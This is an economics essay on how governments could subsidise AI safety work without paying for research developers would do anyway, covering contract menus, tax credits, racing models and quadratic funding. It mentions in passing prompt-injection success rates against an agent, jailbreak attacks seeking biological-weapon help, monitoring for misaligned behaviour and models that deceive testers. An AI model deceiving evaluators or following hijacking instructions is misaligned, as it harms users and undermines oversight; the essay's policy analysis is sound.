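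It is unclear whether a government should have used the amount promised or the amount received as the baseline. Suppose the promise amounted to 20 units of computing power and the team received 1.5. A grant that raised the team's computing power to 6 units would have quadrupled it, but a government that set the baseline at 20 would have counted none of the increase as additional. A government that set the baseline at 1.5 would have paid OpenAI for some of the computing power the company had already promised to provide for free. Other developers might then learn that breaking a pledge makes them eligible for a subsidy.

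Arbel favours subsidies for safety research, arguing that they could redirect a lot of effort because developers do so little of this research without subsidies. The superalignment figure is fairly weak evidence for this. It describes one team that worked on a long-term problem, and OpenAI now does a great deal of safety work elsewhere. The figure better supports the narrower claim that developers neglect research that doesn't help them release the next model.

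Anthropic's case is less clear. In February 2026, Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. That weakened its promise about what it would do after a bad test result, but it doesn't seem to have stopped testing. Its cards from May and July still report evaluations for biological weapons and automated AI research.

A contract that paid only for evaluations wouldn't cover a developer's decision to delay a release. A government might get more from paying the developer to commit to a delay if a test goes badly, but this could be very expensive, and the developer might have delayed anyway. OpenAI, for instance, says it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new safeguards until the work complied.

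### Why the baseline is hard to measure

Developers don't publish safety budgets that a government could compare. System cards describe tests and results, but rarely the resources they used. OpenAI's figure of 200,000 chip-hours is an exception, but it covers only part of one activity. OpenAI also withholds parts of the internal report summarised in the Astra card's account of safeguards, because they could help attackers.

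*GPT 5.5*, another review by thezvi, shows that developers run different tests and describe them in different amounts of detail, which also makes their cards hard to compare. A government that compared two companies by counting the evaluations in their cards could end up measuring differences in how they write reports.

A full set of accounts would still leave the problem of deciding what counts as safety. Much of the same staff time and computing serves several purposes:

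- Gray Swan estimated that attacks hidden in outside content succeeded against Astra 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes the model safer. It also makes it easier to sell, because few businesses want an agent that a malicious web page can hijack.
- OpenAI's AI-research tests include fixing 41 real bugs from its own experiments. OpenAI uses the results to judge whether AI might speed up its own development dangerously, but a model that can fix those bugs is also very useful to its researchers.
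- OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company now monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users have it work with tools, at "significant compute cost". Business customers can receive alerts from the same system, so it is partly a product feature.

A developer that spends $20 million on protecting its agents from being hijacked could reasonably count all, half or none of that as safety spending. If a subsidy covers only spending above the baseline, the developer has a reason to count as little as possible before the programme begins and as much as possible afterwards. It could then report $20 million of new safety work without changing what it does.

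### Safety scores that rise with capability

A government could try to avoid the accounting problem by paying for results, such as a higher score on a safety benchmark, but some safety scores rise as models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) examined this across dozens of language models. It combined each model's results on standard ability tests into a single capability score, then calculated how closely that score correlated with scores on various safety benchmarks across the models.

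Scores on several benchmarks, including ones for truthfulness and moral knowledge, rose closely with model capability. Paying developers for higher truthfulness scores would therefore have rewarded them for building the stronger models they were going to build anyway. Scores on other benchmarks, including some tests of bias, did not rise closely with capability. On a test of hazardous knowledge, more capable models tended to be more dangerous.

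The study covers models from 2024 and earlier. Newer models tend to be more capable and also to have had more safety training, so safety work may explain part of the correlation. Improvements that come from capability can also make models safer, but a government doesn't need to pay for them.

Arbel accepts that the difficulty of telling safety research from capability research is the most serious objection to subsidies, but argues that developers already have so much reason to invest in capabilities that elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy would be irrational. This may well be right about deliberate diversion. But a developer paid for a score that is already rising can collect the money without any scheme, simply by carrying on as planned.

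Not every safety score behaves this way. OpenAI tested several models on a fixed set of attacks designed to extract dangerous biological help. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the attacks in the "high risk" category, and GPT-6 Luna refused 73.8%. Luna is cheaper and did worse than Sol on every test in one of OpenAI's main sets of biology evaluations, so greater ability can't explain the difference. The comparison somewhat overstates Luna's advantage, since the attacks were designed to work against earlier models and Luna may refuse more requests of all kinds. But OpenAI's new training against such attacks probably accounts for much of the gap.

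One way to adjust for capability is to pay only for

$$\Delta S - \beta\,\Delta C$$

where $\Delta S$ is the rise in the safety score, $\Delta C$ is the rise in general capability, and $\beta$ is the number of safety points that usually come with each point of capability. If a safety score rises by 12 points and capability by 5, and $\beta$ is 2, then the government pays for 2 points. The estimate of $\beta$ would be rough, because it has to come from a small number of models that developers trained in different ways.

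The adjustment also solves only part of the problem. Luna's resistance to attacks would score well under this formula, even though OpenAI achieved it without a government payment. A government would still need to know what safety training the developer had already planned.

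## What contract theory says about paying for work that may happen anyway

A government that can't see what a developer had planned can sometimes design its contracts so that the developer's choice among them reveals the plan. The idea comes from the study of public procurement, where Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole analysed how a government should buy from a firm that knows its own costs better than the government does. The government offers several contracts, which economists call a menu, and sets the terms so that low-cost and high-cost firms do best by picking different ones.

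Mason and Plantinga (2013), in *The additionality problem with offsets*, applied the idea to forests. A landowner who sells a carbon offset agrees to keep or plant trees, but only she knows how much forest she would have had without the payment. Paying every landowner at the same rate can be very wasteful. Mason (2018), in *Optimal Contracts for Discouraging Deforestation with Risk Averse Agents*, notes that the United States has about 400 million acres of non-federal forest and lost an average of 1.3 million acres a year between 1982 and 1997. In the extreme case, a subsidy for every forested acre would pay for all 400 million each year, even though landowners would have cleared less than 1% of them without it.

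AI developers have a hidden baseline too, meaning that they know how much safety work they would do unpaid and the government does not.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer would run either 8 or 2 units of evaluations without any payment, where a unit is a standard package of tests. The government considers these two baselines equally likely. It can count the units the developer delivers, but it can't tell which ones the developer had already planned. Running $a$ units beyond the baseline costs the developer $a^2/2$ million dollars, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. The government gains $4 million from each added unit and nothing extra from units that would have happened anyway.

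The simplest offer is a flat price of $p$ million dollars for every unit delivered. The developer adds units until the next one would cost more than $p$, which means it adds $p$ units. But the government also pays for the baseline, which is 5 units on average. Its average net gain is

$$4p - p(5 + p) = -p - p^2$$

The government loses at every positive price. At $2 million per unit, for instance, the developer adds 2 units worth $8 million, but the government pays $14 million on average, $10 million of it for tests the developer would have run anyway.

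If the government knew each developer's baseline, it would buy 4 added units from either kind of developer, because a fifth would cost more than it was worth. Those 4 units cost the developer $8 million and are worth $16 million to the government. The government would pay $8 million for a total of 12 units from a developer with a baseline of 8, or 6 units from one with a baseline of 2, and would net $8 million either way.

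The government can't just ask developers for their baselines, because a seller who earns money only for additional work has a reason to under-report what it already does (Krautkraemer and Schwartz 2023, *Are Additional Payments for Environmental Services Efficient?*). Letting the developer choose between the two contracts does no better. A developer with a baseline of 8 takes the 6-unit contract, adds nothing and keeps the full $8 million. The government loses $8 million on that developer and gains $8 million on a low-baseline one, so it breaks even on average.

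The best menu offers 4 units for $2 million or 12 units for $10 million. A low-baseline developer takes the smaller contract, adds 2 units at a cost of $2 million and breaks even. A high-baseline developer gains $2 million from either contract. It can take the smaller one without adding any units, or take the larger one and spend $8 million of the $10 million on adding 4 units. The government could add a few dollars to the larger contract so that this developer prefers it. The government nets $6 million from each kind of developer.

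| Offer | Baseline of 8 | Baseline of 2 | Government's average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines known | 12 units for $8m, adds 4 | 6 units for $8m, adds 4 | $8m |
| Same two contracts, baselines hidden | 6 units for $8m, adds 0 | 6 units for $8m, adds 4 | $0 |
| Only 12 units for $8m | Accepts, adds 4 | Refuses | $4m |
| Best menu | 12 units for $10m, adds 4 | 4 units for $2m, adds 2 | $6m |

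The high-baseline developer makes a $2 million profit because it knows something that the government doesn't. Economists call this profit an information rent. The government can reduce it only by making the smaller contract less tempting, which means buying less from developers that do little testing on their own, even though those are the developers from which it might most want more.

### How much to buy from a low-baseline developer

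The example follows a general rule. Let $h$ be the share of developers with high baselines, $v$ the value of an added unit, and $a$ the number of units that a low-baseline developer adds. The government pays the low-baseline developer its cost, $a^2/2$. It has to leave a high-baseline developer a profit of the same size, since that is what the developer could collect by taking the smaller contract and adding nothing. The high-baseline developer still adds $v$ units, which are worth $v^2$ and cost $v^2/2$. The government's average net gain per developer is therefore

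$$(1-h)\left(va - \frac{a^2}{2}\right) + h\left(\frac{v^2}{2} - \frac{a^2}{2}\right)$$

Raising $a$ slightly brings in $(1-h)(v-a)$ from low-baseline developers and costs $ha$ in extra profit for high-baseline ones. The government should stop when the two are equal, which gives

$$a = (1-h)v$$

When $h$ is one half and $v$ is 4, this gives the 2 added units in the menu above. If 90% of developers had high baselines, the government would buy only 0.4 of a unit from the rest, because a more generous small contract would mostly go to developers that add nothing.

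The rule holds as long as the smaller contract requires no more work than the high baseline. When baselines are close together, a high-baseline developer that takes the smaller contract also has to do some extra work, which makes it worthwhile for the government to buy more. With baselines of 8 and 7, for example, the government does best by buying 3 added units from the low-baseline developer rather than 2, and it nets $6.5 million on average.

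Not knowing the baseline costs the government $h(1-h)v^2/2$ per developer. This loss is largest when the two kinds of developer are equally common, and in the example it is $2 million. A government shouldn't spend more than this loss per developer on finding out the baseline, however accurate the investigation.

Much the same logic applies to buying research from someone whose costs are hidden. In Wang (2026), in *Contracting for Information*, a researcher may be efficient or inefficient, and only the researcher finds out which. The best contract generally buys the ideal amount of information from the efficient researcher and no more than the ideal amount from the inefficient one. In the basic case, the buyer acts as though the inefficient researcher's cost were

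$$\theta_L + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}(\theta_L - \theta_H)$$

where $\theta_L$ is the inefficient researcher's true cost, $\theta_H$ is the efficient researcher's, and $\alpha$ is the chance that the researcher is efficient. If the two costs are 2 and 1 and the chance is one half, the buyer treats the inefficient researcher's cost as 3. The extra 1 reflects the profit that a larger purchase would hand to efficient researchers.

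In Wang's model, the researcher can also invest in tools beforehand, which makes low costs more likely. With two possible cost levels, the buyer may encourage too little of this investment because some of the benefit goes to the researcher. This could apply to evaluators, who may not build better testing software if a government drives its fees down to cost.

### What menus save in forestry

Mason and Plantinga simulated a national programme that added 61 million acres of forest. The government spent $5.3 billion less with a menu than with a uniform subsidy, but landowners' own costs rose by $110 million because a government using a menu doesn't buy from the cheapest combination of sellers. The menu in the evaluation example has the same flaw. It adds 4 units at one kind of developer and 2 at the other, at an average cost of $5 million, whereas adding 3 at each would cost $4.5 million.

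*How well can we predict land use?*, a lecture by Plantinga, one of the two economists, breaks down an earlier version of the results by state. Dividing its cost figures by the acres added shows that the menu cost the government between about $57 and $67 per added acre in Alabama, in Minnesota, and in western Oregon and Washington. The uniform subsidy cost about $130 in Minnesota, $330 in Alabama and $1,140 in western Oregon and Washington. The menu saved proportionally most where the programme added the fewest acres. If that carries over to AI safety, a government would gain most from a menu when buying the kinds of work that developers already do a lot of, though it could also avoid buying those.

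These savings come from simulations based on the assumption that landowners behave as the model predicts, so they aren't evidence that a government has run such a menu successfully.

Each forest contract instead combines a price per acre with a clawback, a lump sum that the landowner gives up. The landowner still receives money overall. In the evaluation example, a price of $2 million per unit with a clawback of $6 million would pay a low-baseline developer the same $2 million for 4 units. But a high-baseline developer could choose those terms, deliver 10 units and collect $14 million for only 2 units more than it would have delivered anyway, so the government would need to cap the number of units it pays for.

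The information rent is a transfer from taxpayers to the developer, but raising the money also has a cost. Mason notes that taxes discourage work and investment, and he uses a figure of $1.30 for what each dollar of tax costs society. At that rate, the $2 million rent in the example costs society about $600,000 on top of the transfer itself.

### What the example takes for granted

In the example, the government knows that the baseline is either 8 or 2, how common each is, what extra work costs and what it is worth. It makes one offer, which the developer can't negotiate, and never deals with the developer again. Every unit of work is equally useful, and the government can check that the developer has delivered it.

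Mason acknowledges that it "may not be an innocuous assumption" that the buyer knows how types are distributed. In forestry, a government can at least estimate the distribution. Plantinga reports that statistical models predicted Alabama's total forest area in 1992 to within 1 or 2%. Predictions for individual landowners would be much less accurate, so one could at best estimate a range. On Alabama's best land, the estimated range for the share in forest was 1% to 48.5%. A government dealing with thousands of landowners can work with a range that wide, because it only needs to know roughly how many fall in each part of it.

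There are only about five leading AI developers, too few to support a statistical estimate. The menu is also sensitive to small errors. Suppose the government believes the high baseline is 8 when it is really 7. The 12-unit contract then requires the developer to add 5 units at a cost of $12.5 million, but pays only $10 million. The developer takes the 4-unit contract instead, adds nothing and collects $2 million. This one-unit error cuts the government's average net gain from $6 million to $2 million.

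Getting the shares wrong can also be expensive. A government that thought only 10% of developers had high baselines would offer a generous small contract. If the true share was 80%, the government would net about $2.8 million per developer, instead of the $6.7 million it would have netted with the right menu.

When there are few sellers, a one-off offer is also unrealistic because the government will deal with the same companies again next year. A developer that reveals a high baseline by choosing the larger contract may expect tougher terms next time, so it has a reason to hide its baseline now or do less unpaid work before the next contract (the ratchet effect). Developers with few rivals can also reject the menu and bargain, and the evidence on testing access suggests they have plenty of bargaining power.

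However, a government that deals with five companies can study each one closely, which would be impractical with thousands of landowners. In the example, the government could reasonably spend up to $2 million per developer to learn the baseline exactly. I expect direct investigation to be more useful than a menu for the largest developers, and a menu to make more sense for a programme with many smaller companies or university groups.

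An auction would not avoid the problem, because the developer that can bid lowest is the one that would do the work anyway. Suppose the government asks for 8 units of evaluations and gives the contract to the lowest bidder. A developer with a baseline of 8 can bid almost nothing, since it will run the tests regardless. A developer with a baseline of 2 would have to spend $18 million on 6 more units, so it can't compete. The government would pay very little but get no additional work.

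The theory also assumes that a developer will sign any profitable contract. Jack and Jayachandran argue in *Self-Selection into Payments for Ecosystem Services Programs* that landholders who planned to conserve anyway would always enrol if nothing else affected the decision, but that the hassle and upfront cost of signing up also matter. For an AI developer, $2 million may be too little to justify letting government inspectors see its records. A refusal saves the government money if the developer would have done most of the work anyway, but loses useful work if it would have done little.

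### Work that is hard to count

The example treats evaluation units as identical, but much useful safety work is hard to count. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when someone divides their effort among several tasks, paying for the tasks the buyer can measure draws effort away from those the buyer can't. The usual illustration is a teacher who is paid based on test scores and stops teaching anything that isn't on the test.

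Suppose a safety team has 100 working days to divide between standard tests, which the government can count, and open-ended attempts to find new failures, which it can't. After $m$ days on either kind of work, the next day of that kind is worth $100 - m$ thousand dollars to the developer, so each day is worth less than the last. Without a payment, the team spends 50 days on each.

The government then pays $20,000 for each day of standard testing. The team moves time across until a further day is worth the same on either kind of work:

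$$120 - m = 100 - (100 - m)$$

The developer now spends 60 days on standard tests and 40 on open-ended work. The government pays $1.2 million and records 10 more days of testing, but the developer has done no more safety work in total. If open-ended work finds more serious problems than standard tests do, the payment has made things worse.

A developer that could hire more staff would not have to cut open-ended work as much. But experienced safety researchers are scarce, and money doesn't produce new ones quickly. Standard-test payments would still draw time away from open-ended work even if the government knew the 50-day baseline exactly and paid only for tests beyond it.

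Holmström and Milgrom's result implies that weak incentives, or a fixed payment that doesn't depend on the count, can be better than strong ones when the uncounted work matters enough. They also suggest giving counted and uncounted work to different people. For example, a government could buy standard tests from a contractor and fund exploratory research separately through fixed grants. The case for weak incentives conflicts with the screening theory, which relies on counting units and paying precisely for them. Menus therefore seem better suited to routine evaluations than to alignment research.

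### Findings that the researcher can hide

Research is also harder to contract for because the researcher often learns how a project is going before the funder does. Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, studies a funder who hires someone to work on a project that may or may not be promising. Both sides can see a final success, such as a drug that works in a trial. Before that, the researcher may privately make a finding that shows the project is promising. He can hide such a finding or claim one he doesn't have.

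The funder would like to pay less once the project looks good. Suppose a month of work on a new way to detect deception in AI models costs a researcher $1 million. If the chance of success that month is 10%, the bonus for success must be at least $10 million to cover his costs on average. After a promising result raises the chance to 50%, $2 million is enough. But if the funder cuts the bonus as soon as the researcher reports the result, he will hide it. He then has a 50% chance of $10 million, which leaves him $4 million ahead on average after the month's costs.

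In Li's model, the funder gains nothing from making the bonus depend on reports. One of the best contracts sets success bonuses in advance that depend only on how much time has passed. The bonuses rise during an initial research stage and then fall to a low, constant level. A researcher who has found nothing by then gives up, while one with a promising result carries on. Being able to verify a finding doesn't help the funder, because the researcher can still choose not to report it.

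For a government buying alignment research, this suggests defining success beforehand, perhaps as a detection method that passes a government-designed test, and setting in advance how large the bonus will be at each date. Li notes that the National Institutes of Health already do something similar. They generally set each year's grant amount at the start and use progress reports to decide whether to continue. But if researchers can also hide a success, rising bonuses give them a reason to delay reporting it, and under some conditions a schedule that never rises is better.

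The finding a government most needs from a safety evaluation is usually bad news, such as evidence that a model deceives its testers. Li finds conditions under which a researcher has no reason to hide bad news from the funder, who responds by ending the project. But the researcher in Li's model has nothing else at stake, while a developer about to launch a product has a lot to lose from bad results. A payment schedule alone is therefore unlikely to get the developer to disclose them.

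### Whether added safety work lowers risk in a race

The example also assumes that each added unit of safety work is worth $4 million. This could be too high if developers are racing, because a developer may respond to a safer model by moving faster. The true value could even be negative if the payment helps developers build more powerful models.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled a subsidy for computing power. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance. Better performance raises its chance of winning a prize, while a disaster hurts everyone. Safety and performance follow

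$$s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}, \qquad p = B X_p^{\beta}$$

where $s$ is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, $p$ is performance, and $X_s$ and $X_p$ are the computing power it spends on each. $A$ and $B$ describe how productive the developer is, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how quickly each kind of spending pays off, and $\theta$ describes how much harder safety gets as performance improves.

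When developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely if $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$, and less likely if it is smaller. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1. If $\theta$ is 1.5 and a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, $s$ falls by about 16%, which would lower an 80% chance of avoiding disaster to 77%. If $\theta$ is 0.5, doubling both raises $s$ by about 19%. Nobody knows the real value of $\theta$ for advanced AI, so nobody can tell from the model whether a general subsidy would help.

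A large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer keep up and it can concentrate on safety. But a small subsidy can increase the risk by making the race closer. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals also often reduces safety, because the rivals cut corners to stay competitive.

Jensen and colleagues found these results by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of values, and they say the results are not strict mathematical proofs. The result for very large subsidies also depends on the prize being fixed. If developers value more powerful AI for its own sake, the favoured developer may keep trying to improve performance even after its rivals have dropped out.

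The subsidy in this model makes computing power cheaper for any purpose, so it is a poor guide to a contract that pays only for evaluations. It is more relevant to payments with loose conditions, such as free computing time that a developer can divert to training. A payment for work that would have happened anyway also frees up the developer's own money. In the model, such a lump sum would change nothing, because developers can already spend as much as they find worthwhile. But a real company that is short of cash could use the freed money to make its models more powerful, in which case the payment would be harmful as well as wasteful.

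Subsidies aimed at safety itself do better in Tsoy's October 2026 model of a provider and the firms that use its chatbot. A subsidy can raise the total amount of safety training, but only if it goes to the right company, because the firms cut back any safety training of their own when the provider does more.

Suppose each firm wants the equivalent of 100 units of safety data behind its chatbot. The provider supplies 60 and each firm adds 40. If a subsidy to the provider raises its contribution to 80, each firm cuts its own to 20 and the total stays at 100. A subsidy to the firms increases the total. In this model, $\beta$ measures how easily the chatbot learns to avoid accidents. If $\beta$ is 1, a 20% cut in the firms' data costs raises the total to about 112. Each firm then supplies about 52 units, and the government pays a fifth of the cost of all of them, or about 88 cents for each dollar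 of added work. If the provider already does so much that the firms do nothing, the subsidy should go to the provider instead.

A government that looked only at the provider's accounts would see 20 extra units and conclude that its subsidy had worked. To measure additionality, it would also have to check whether the provider's customers had cut back.

In the same model, audits that enforce a minimum level of safety also raise investment or leave it unchanged, and they need less public money than subsidies. But they reduce companies' profits, and a very strict minimum could drive the provider out of the market. These results assume perfect enforcement. The model also has a single provider and leaves out catastrophic risks, so it can't show what happens when several developers race to build the most powerful AI.

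*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026) models a race among three AI developers, each of which chooses how much of its computing power to put into making AI more capable. A developer that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them wipes out the value of all three. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces the danger later. In the baseline, developers put 50% of their computing power into capability research and 5% into safety. They go from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The paper takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and treats them as illustrations rather than estimates.

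When safety research becomes 25% more productive, developers in the paper's model speed up, because an extra month of delay now removes less danger while the reward for beating rivals is as large as before. They raise their capability research from 50% to 61% of computing power, which by the paper's formula shortens the race by about a month. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%, but it would have fallen to 63% if developers had kept their pace, so speeding up cancels about a quarter of the improvement. Across the larger productivity improvements that the paper tests, it cancels between 26% and 34%.

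Most of the benefit therefore remains. The paper also considers requiring every developer to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 67.5% with a 10% share and to 53.6% with a 25% share. Limiting speed reduces the chance much more. If every developer also had to keep to the pace that is best for the group, the chance with a 25% share would be 4.1%.

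The model can't be used to estimate how much safety work a subsidy would add, because it fixes each developer's safety share. If developers in the model could choose that share, they would move the computing power they use to serve customers into safety, because serving customers earns them nothing. Real developers would not do this, because their customers pay them. The share that developers give back also comes from the 75% scenario and could well be different if the danger is lower.

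UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which each developer puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms join the race. When there are only a few firms, giving them more resources may improve safety, because they then have enough to work on both speed and safety. The effect of a general subsidy therefore depends on the state of the race, as it does in Jensen and colleagues' results.

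The three economists also find that if one company can credibly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In the scenario in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, when one developer slows to the pace that is best for the group, its rivals cut their capability research from 50% to 35% of computing power. This achieves only 27% of the reduction in risk that the same limit would achieve if it bound every developer. A government that paid a single developer to slow down would probably get a fairly small part of the risk reduction it wanted.

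A government could account for racing by reducing the value it puts on each added unit of safety work. If racing cancels 30% of the benefit, a unit in the evaluation example is worth $2.8 million rather than $4 million. Under the best menu, the government then buys 2.8 added units from a high-baseline developer and 1.4 from a low-baseline one, and its average net gain falls from $6 million to about $2.9 million. The gain falls by more than 30% because the government gains less from each unit and also buys fewer units.

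## How tax, grant and subsidy rules set a baseline

Governments seldom offer companies a menu of contracts. Tax authorities and grant-makers usually use cruder rules. Some rules compare a company's spending with its past spending, and others require evidence of what the company would have done without the money. Proposals to subsidise AI safety mostly use the same rules, though a few have no baseline.

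### Proposed tax credits for AI safety

In March 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to put a safety tax credit into that year's budget bill, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). The group's memo, *AI Security Tax Incentive*, proposes a 25% credit for qualifying research in eight areas, from alignment and defence against attacks to data privacy and human-AI collaboration. Developers would have to publish their findings, with redactions where security required them, and keep a public policy on how they manage dangerous capabilities. The credit would expire after ten years.

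A developer's qualifying investments would also have to exceed its spending in the previous year. The memo calls this a maintenance-of-effort provision, the general term for requiring recipients to keep their own spending at or above a past level. Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, writes that the condition ensures the credit rewards new investment "rather than subsidizing existing investments".

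But his own example applies the 25% rate to all of the $40 million that Matrix, an imaginary developer, spends on qualifying research, which gives $10 million. If Matrix had spent $38 million the year before, the government would pay $10 million for $2 million of growth, or $5 for each new dollar of research, even if the credit caused all of the growth. A 25% credit on the increase alone would pay $0.5 million.

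In the illustration, Matrix gets nothing if it spends $38 million again, the same as last year, but gets $9.5 million if it spends one dollar more. Any developer whose safety team is already growing would exceed its previous year's spending, and so qualify, without changing its plans.

The value of the $10 million is also unclear. Haykel calls it the "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income. A $10 million credit cuts a tax bill by $10 million, but exempting $10 million of income from the 21% federal corporate tax saves only $2.1 million. Haykel suggests Congress could make the credit refundable or sellable for developers that are losing money and owe no tax.

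*Tax incentives for AI safety*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would let a developer deduct an extra 50% of its safety costs, such as researchers' salaries, from its taxable income. At a 21% tax rate, this is worth 10.5 cents for each dollar of safety spending. If the deduction covered all safety spending, a developer that already spends $40 million a year on safety would save $4.2 million a year without spending any more on it.

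The most developed proposal is *Racing to Safety* (2026), by law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel. They argue that AI companies spend tens or even hundreds of times as much on capabilities as on safety. They propose a credit for safety research, tax incentives for customers who buy safe products, and a rule that reclaims tax benefits from unsafe developers and puts the money into public safety work. According to Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed a 2025 draft, qualifying costs would include staff training, alignment research, tests against malicious attacks and interpretability. The draft recommends starting with broad categories that the tax authority can verify and refining them later.

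The model is the US tax credit for drugs that treat rare diseases. Arbel argues that drug companies already had plenty of money, and that the credit changed where they spent their next dollar. This is a good answer to the complaint that AI developers are too rich to need subsidies. But drug companies had largely abandoned rare diseases, so a credit for all research on them paid for relatively little that would have happened anyway. AI developers already do a lot of safety testing, so the comparison fits neglected alignment research much better than it fits evaluations.

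The baseline for a customer credit is what customers would have bought without it. Arbel suggests, as an example, a 10% credit on the price of certified AI services. A firm that already spends $1 million a year on a model would receive $100,000 a year once the model was certified, whether or not certification had affected its choice. If every leading model qualified, the credit would mostly be a general discount on AI.

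### Whether developers would relabel capability work

A developer could claim a safety credit for research that mainly makes its models more powerful. Arbel replies that doing so for a modest subsidy would be irrational, especially as developers would risk their reputations.

This reply is fairly convincing about the danger that the subsidy would speed up capability research, because a developer with billions of dollars to spend doesn't need a safety credit to fund another training run. But the developer can still relabel capability costs as safety costs without changing its research, and the government then pays for part of capability work that would have happened anyway.

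The imbalance that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel describe makes it easier to inflate safety spending by reclassifying other work. Suppose a developer spends $40 million on safety and 50 times as much, or $2 billion, on capabilities. If it reclassifies 1% of the capability work as safety, its reported safety spending rises by $20 million, or half. A 25% credit on the increase then pays the developer $5 million for no additional safety work. With Haykel's method, the developer would collect $15 million, because the credit would cover all $60 million.

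Concern for its reputation might deter a developer from lying, but many projects could honestly go under either heading. For example, research on making an agent reliable over a long task would fit the memo's category of "robustness and fail-safe mechanisms", but customers would also pay for that reliability. US tax returns are confidential, so outsiders wouldn't normally see how a company had classified such a project. The duty to publish findings would help, because researchers could at least judge the research the credit had paid for. Arbel acknowledges that companies can, in principle, game tax credits.

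Arbel says that he and Eyal-Cohen designed attestation and audit mechanisms to deal with relabelling. An earlier draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025), suggests that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) draw on its experience of judging research claims, require detailed safety documentation and use industry benchmarks. Narotzki notes that the draft itself raises the concern that tax authorities may lack the expertise to assess claims about AI. Benchmarks are also a weak check where safety scores rise with general capability.

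Better auditing would catch some false claims, but it wouldn't show whether the developer had already planned the genuine safety work. A shorter list of qualifying research would help with both problems, because work with little commercial use is harder to confuse with product development and less likely to go ahead without public funding.

### Government contracts and matching funds

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, wants the government to buy safety work directly. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) recommend that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it sign contracts with the leading developers. The contracts could subsidise computing power for alignment teams, help developers install tools for controlling AI systems, and strengthen the teams that monitor models.

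The recommendation includes no method for estimating what a developer would have done without the contract. Computing power is particularly awkward to subsidise because the company can move its own supply to other work. If an alignment team already expects 100 units from its employer and CAISI provides 30, the company can cut its own share to 70 and use the other 30 to train a more powerful model. To detect this, CAISI would need to see how much computing power the team received in total before and after the contract.

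Fist and colleagues also propose a plan for an emergency in which AI systems automate AI research and create serious risks. The government would encourage developers to move staff and computing power out of the most dangerous research and into safety work or useful applications. CAISI would write guidelines beforehand on how to do this while keeping the companies commercially viable.

If the government paid developers to move researchers from dangerous research, such as automated AI research, to safety work, the baseline would have to cover both. A developer paid to move 1,000 researchers out of automated AI research would have a reason to claim that it had planned to keep them all there, even if it had meant to move half of them anyway. The government would have to guard against developers exaggerating their planned capability research, whereas under a safety credit they gain by understating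 their planned safety work.

The think tank's case for funding verification technology faces fewer of these difficulties. This technology would let one company or country check how another uses its AI chips. Fist and colleagues report that, even by optimistic counts, barely 50 people work on it worldwide, and that much of it has no clear commercial potential. The baseline is therefore probably low. They also suggest that if philanthropists fill the funding gap for start-ups in this area, the National Science Foundation should spend its limited money elsewhere. This is a simple additionality test, but the agency would need to know the philanthropists' plans to apply it.

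Another way to find neglected work is to let developers' own contributions show what they value. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that developers pay the government a fee for insurance against AI disasters, with riskier training runs costing more. The government would use some of the revenue to match developers' contributions to safety research. It would set the match with quadratic financing, a method by Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl. If contributors give a project $c_1, c_2, \dots, c_n$, its total funding is

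$$F = \left(\sqrt{c_1} + \sqrt{c_2} + \dots + \sqrt{c_n}\right)^2$$

and the government pays the difference between $F$ and what they gave. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If a single developer gives $4 million, the project gets $4 million and the government pays nothing.

The formula therefore gives no money to work that only one developer wants, which rules out much ordinary product testing. It favours research that helps everyone, where each company would otherwise wait for the others to pay.

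Quadratic funding doesn't exclude joint research that developers were already funding. Suppose four developers had planned to give $1 million each to a shared project. They could cut their contributions to $250,000 each, and the government would bring the total back up to $4 million. They have a good reason not to cut them, because when all four give equal amounts, an extra dollar from any one of them adds $4 to the project. Either way, the government would pay three-quarters of the cost, including its share of the $4 million that the developers would have raised alone.

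Trout warns about collusion and fraud, and the sums could be large. Two developers that each have a $10 million internal project could agree to pay half of each other's costs. The formula would award $20 million to each project, so the government would pay out $20 million in total even though neither company had spent any more. Such a deal would be easy to arrange because there are only a handful of leading developers, though a regulator might also spot it easily.

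### The US research credit

The United States has had decades of experience with a tax credit that tries to reward only increases in research. Under the Internal Revenue Code's *Credit for increasing research activities*, a company can claim

$$0.20 \times (Q - B)$$

where $Q$ is this year's qualifying research spending and $B$ is the base amount. To find the base amount, a company multiplies its average revenue over the previous four years by a fixed percentage. For older companies, the percentage is the ratio of research to revenue between 1984 and 1988. Newer companies use 3% for their first five years of qualifying research, after which the percentage gradually moves toward their own record. It can never exceed 16%. The formula was still in the law in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation.

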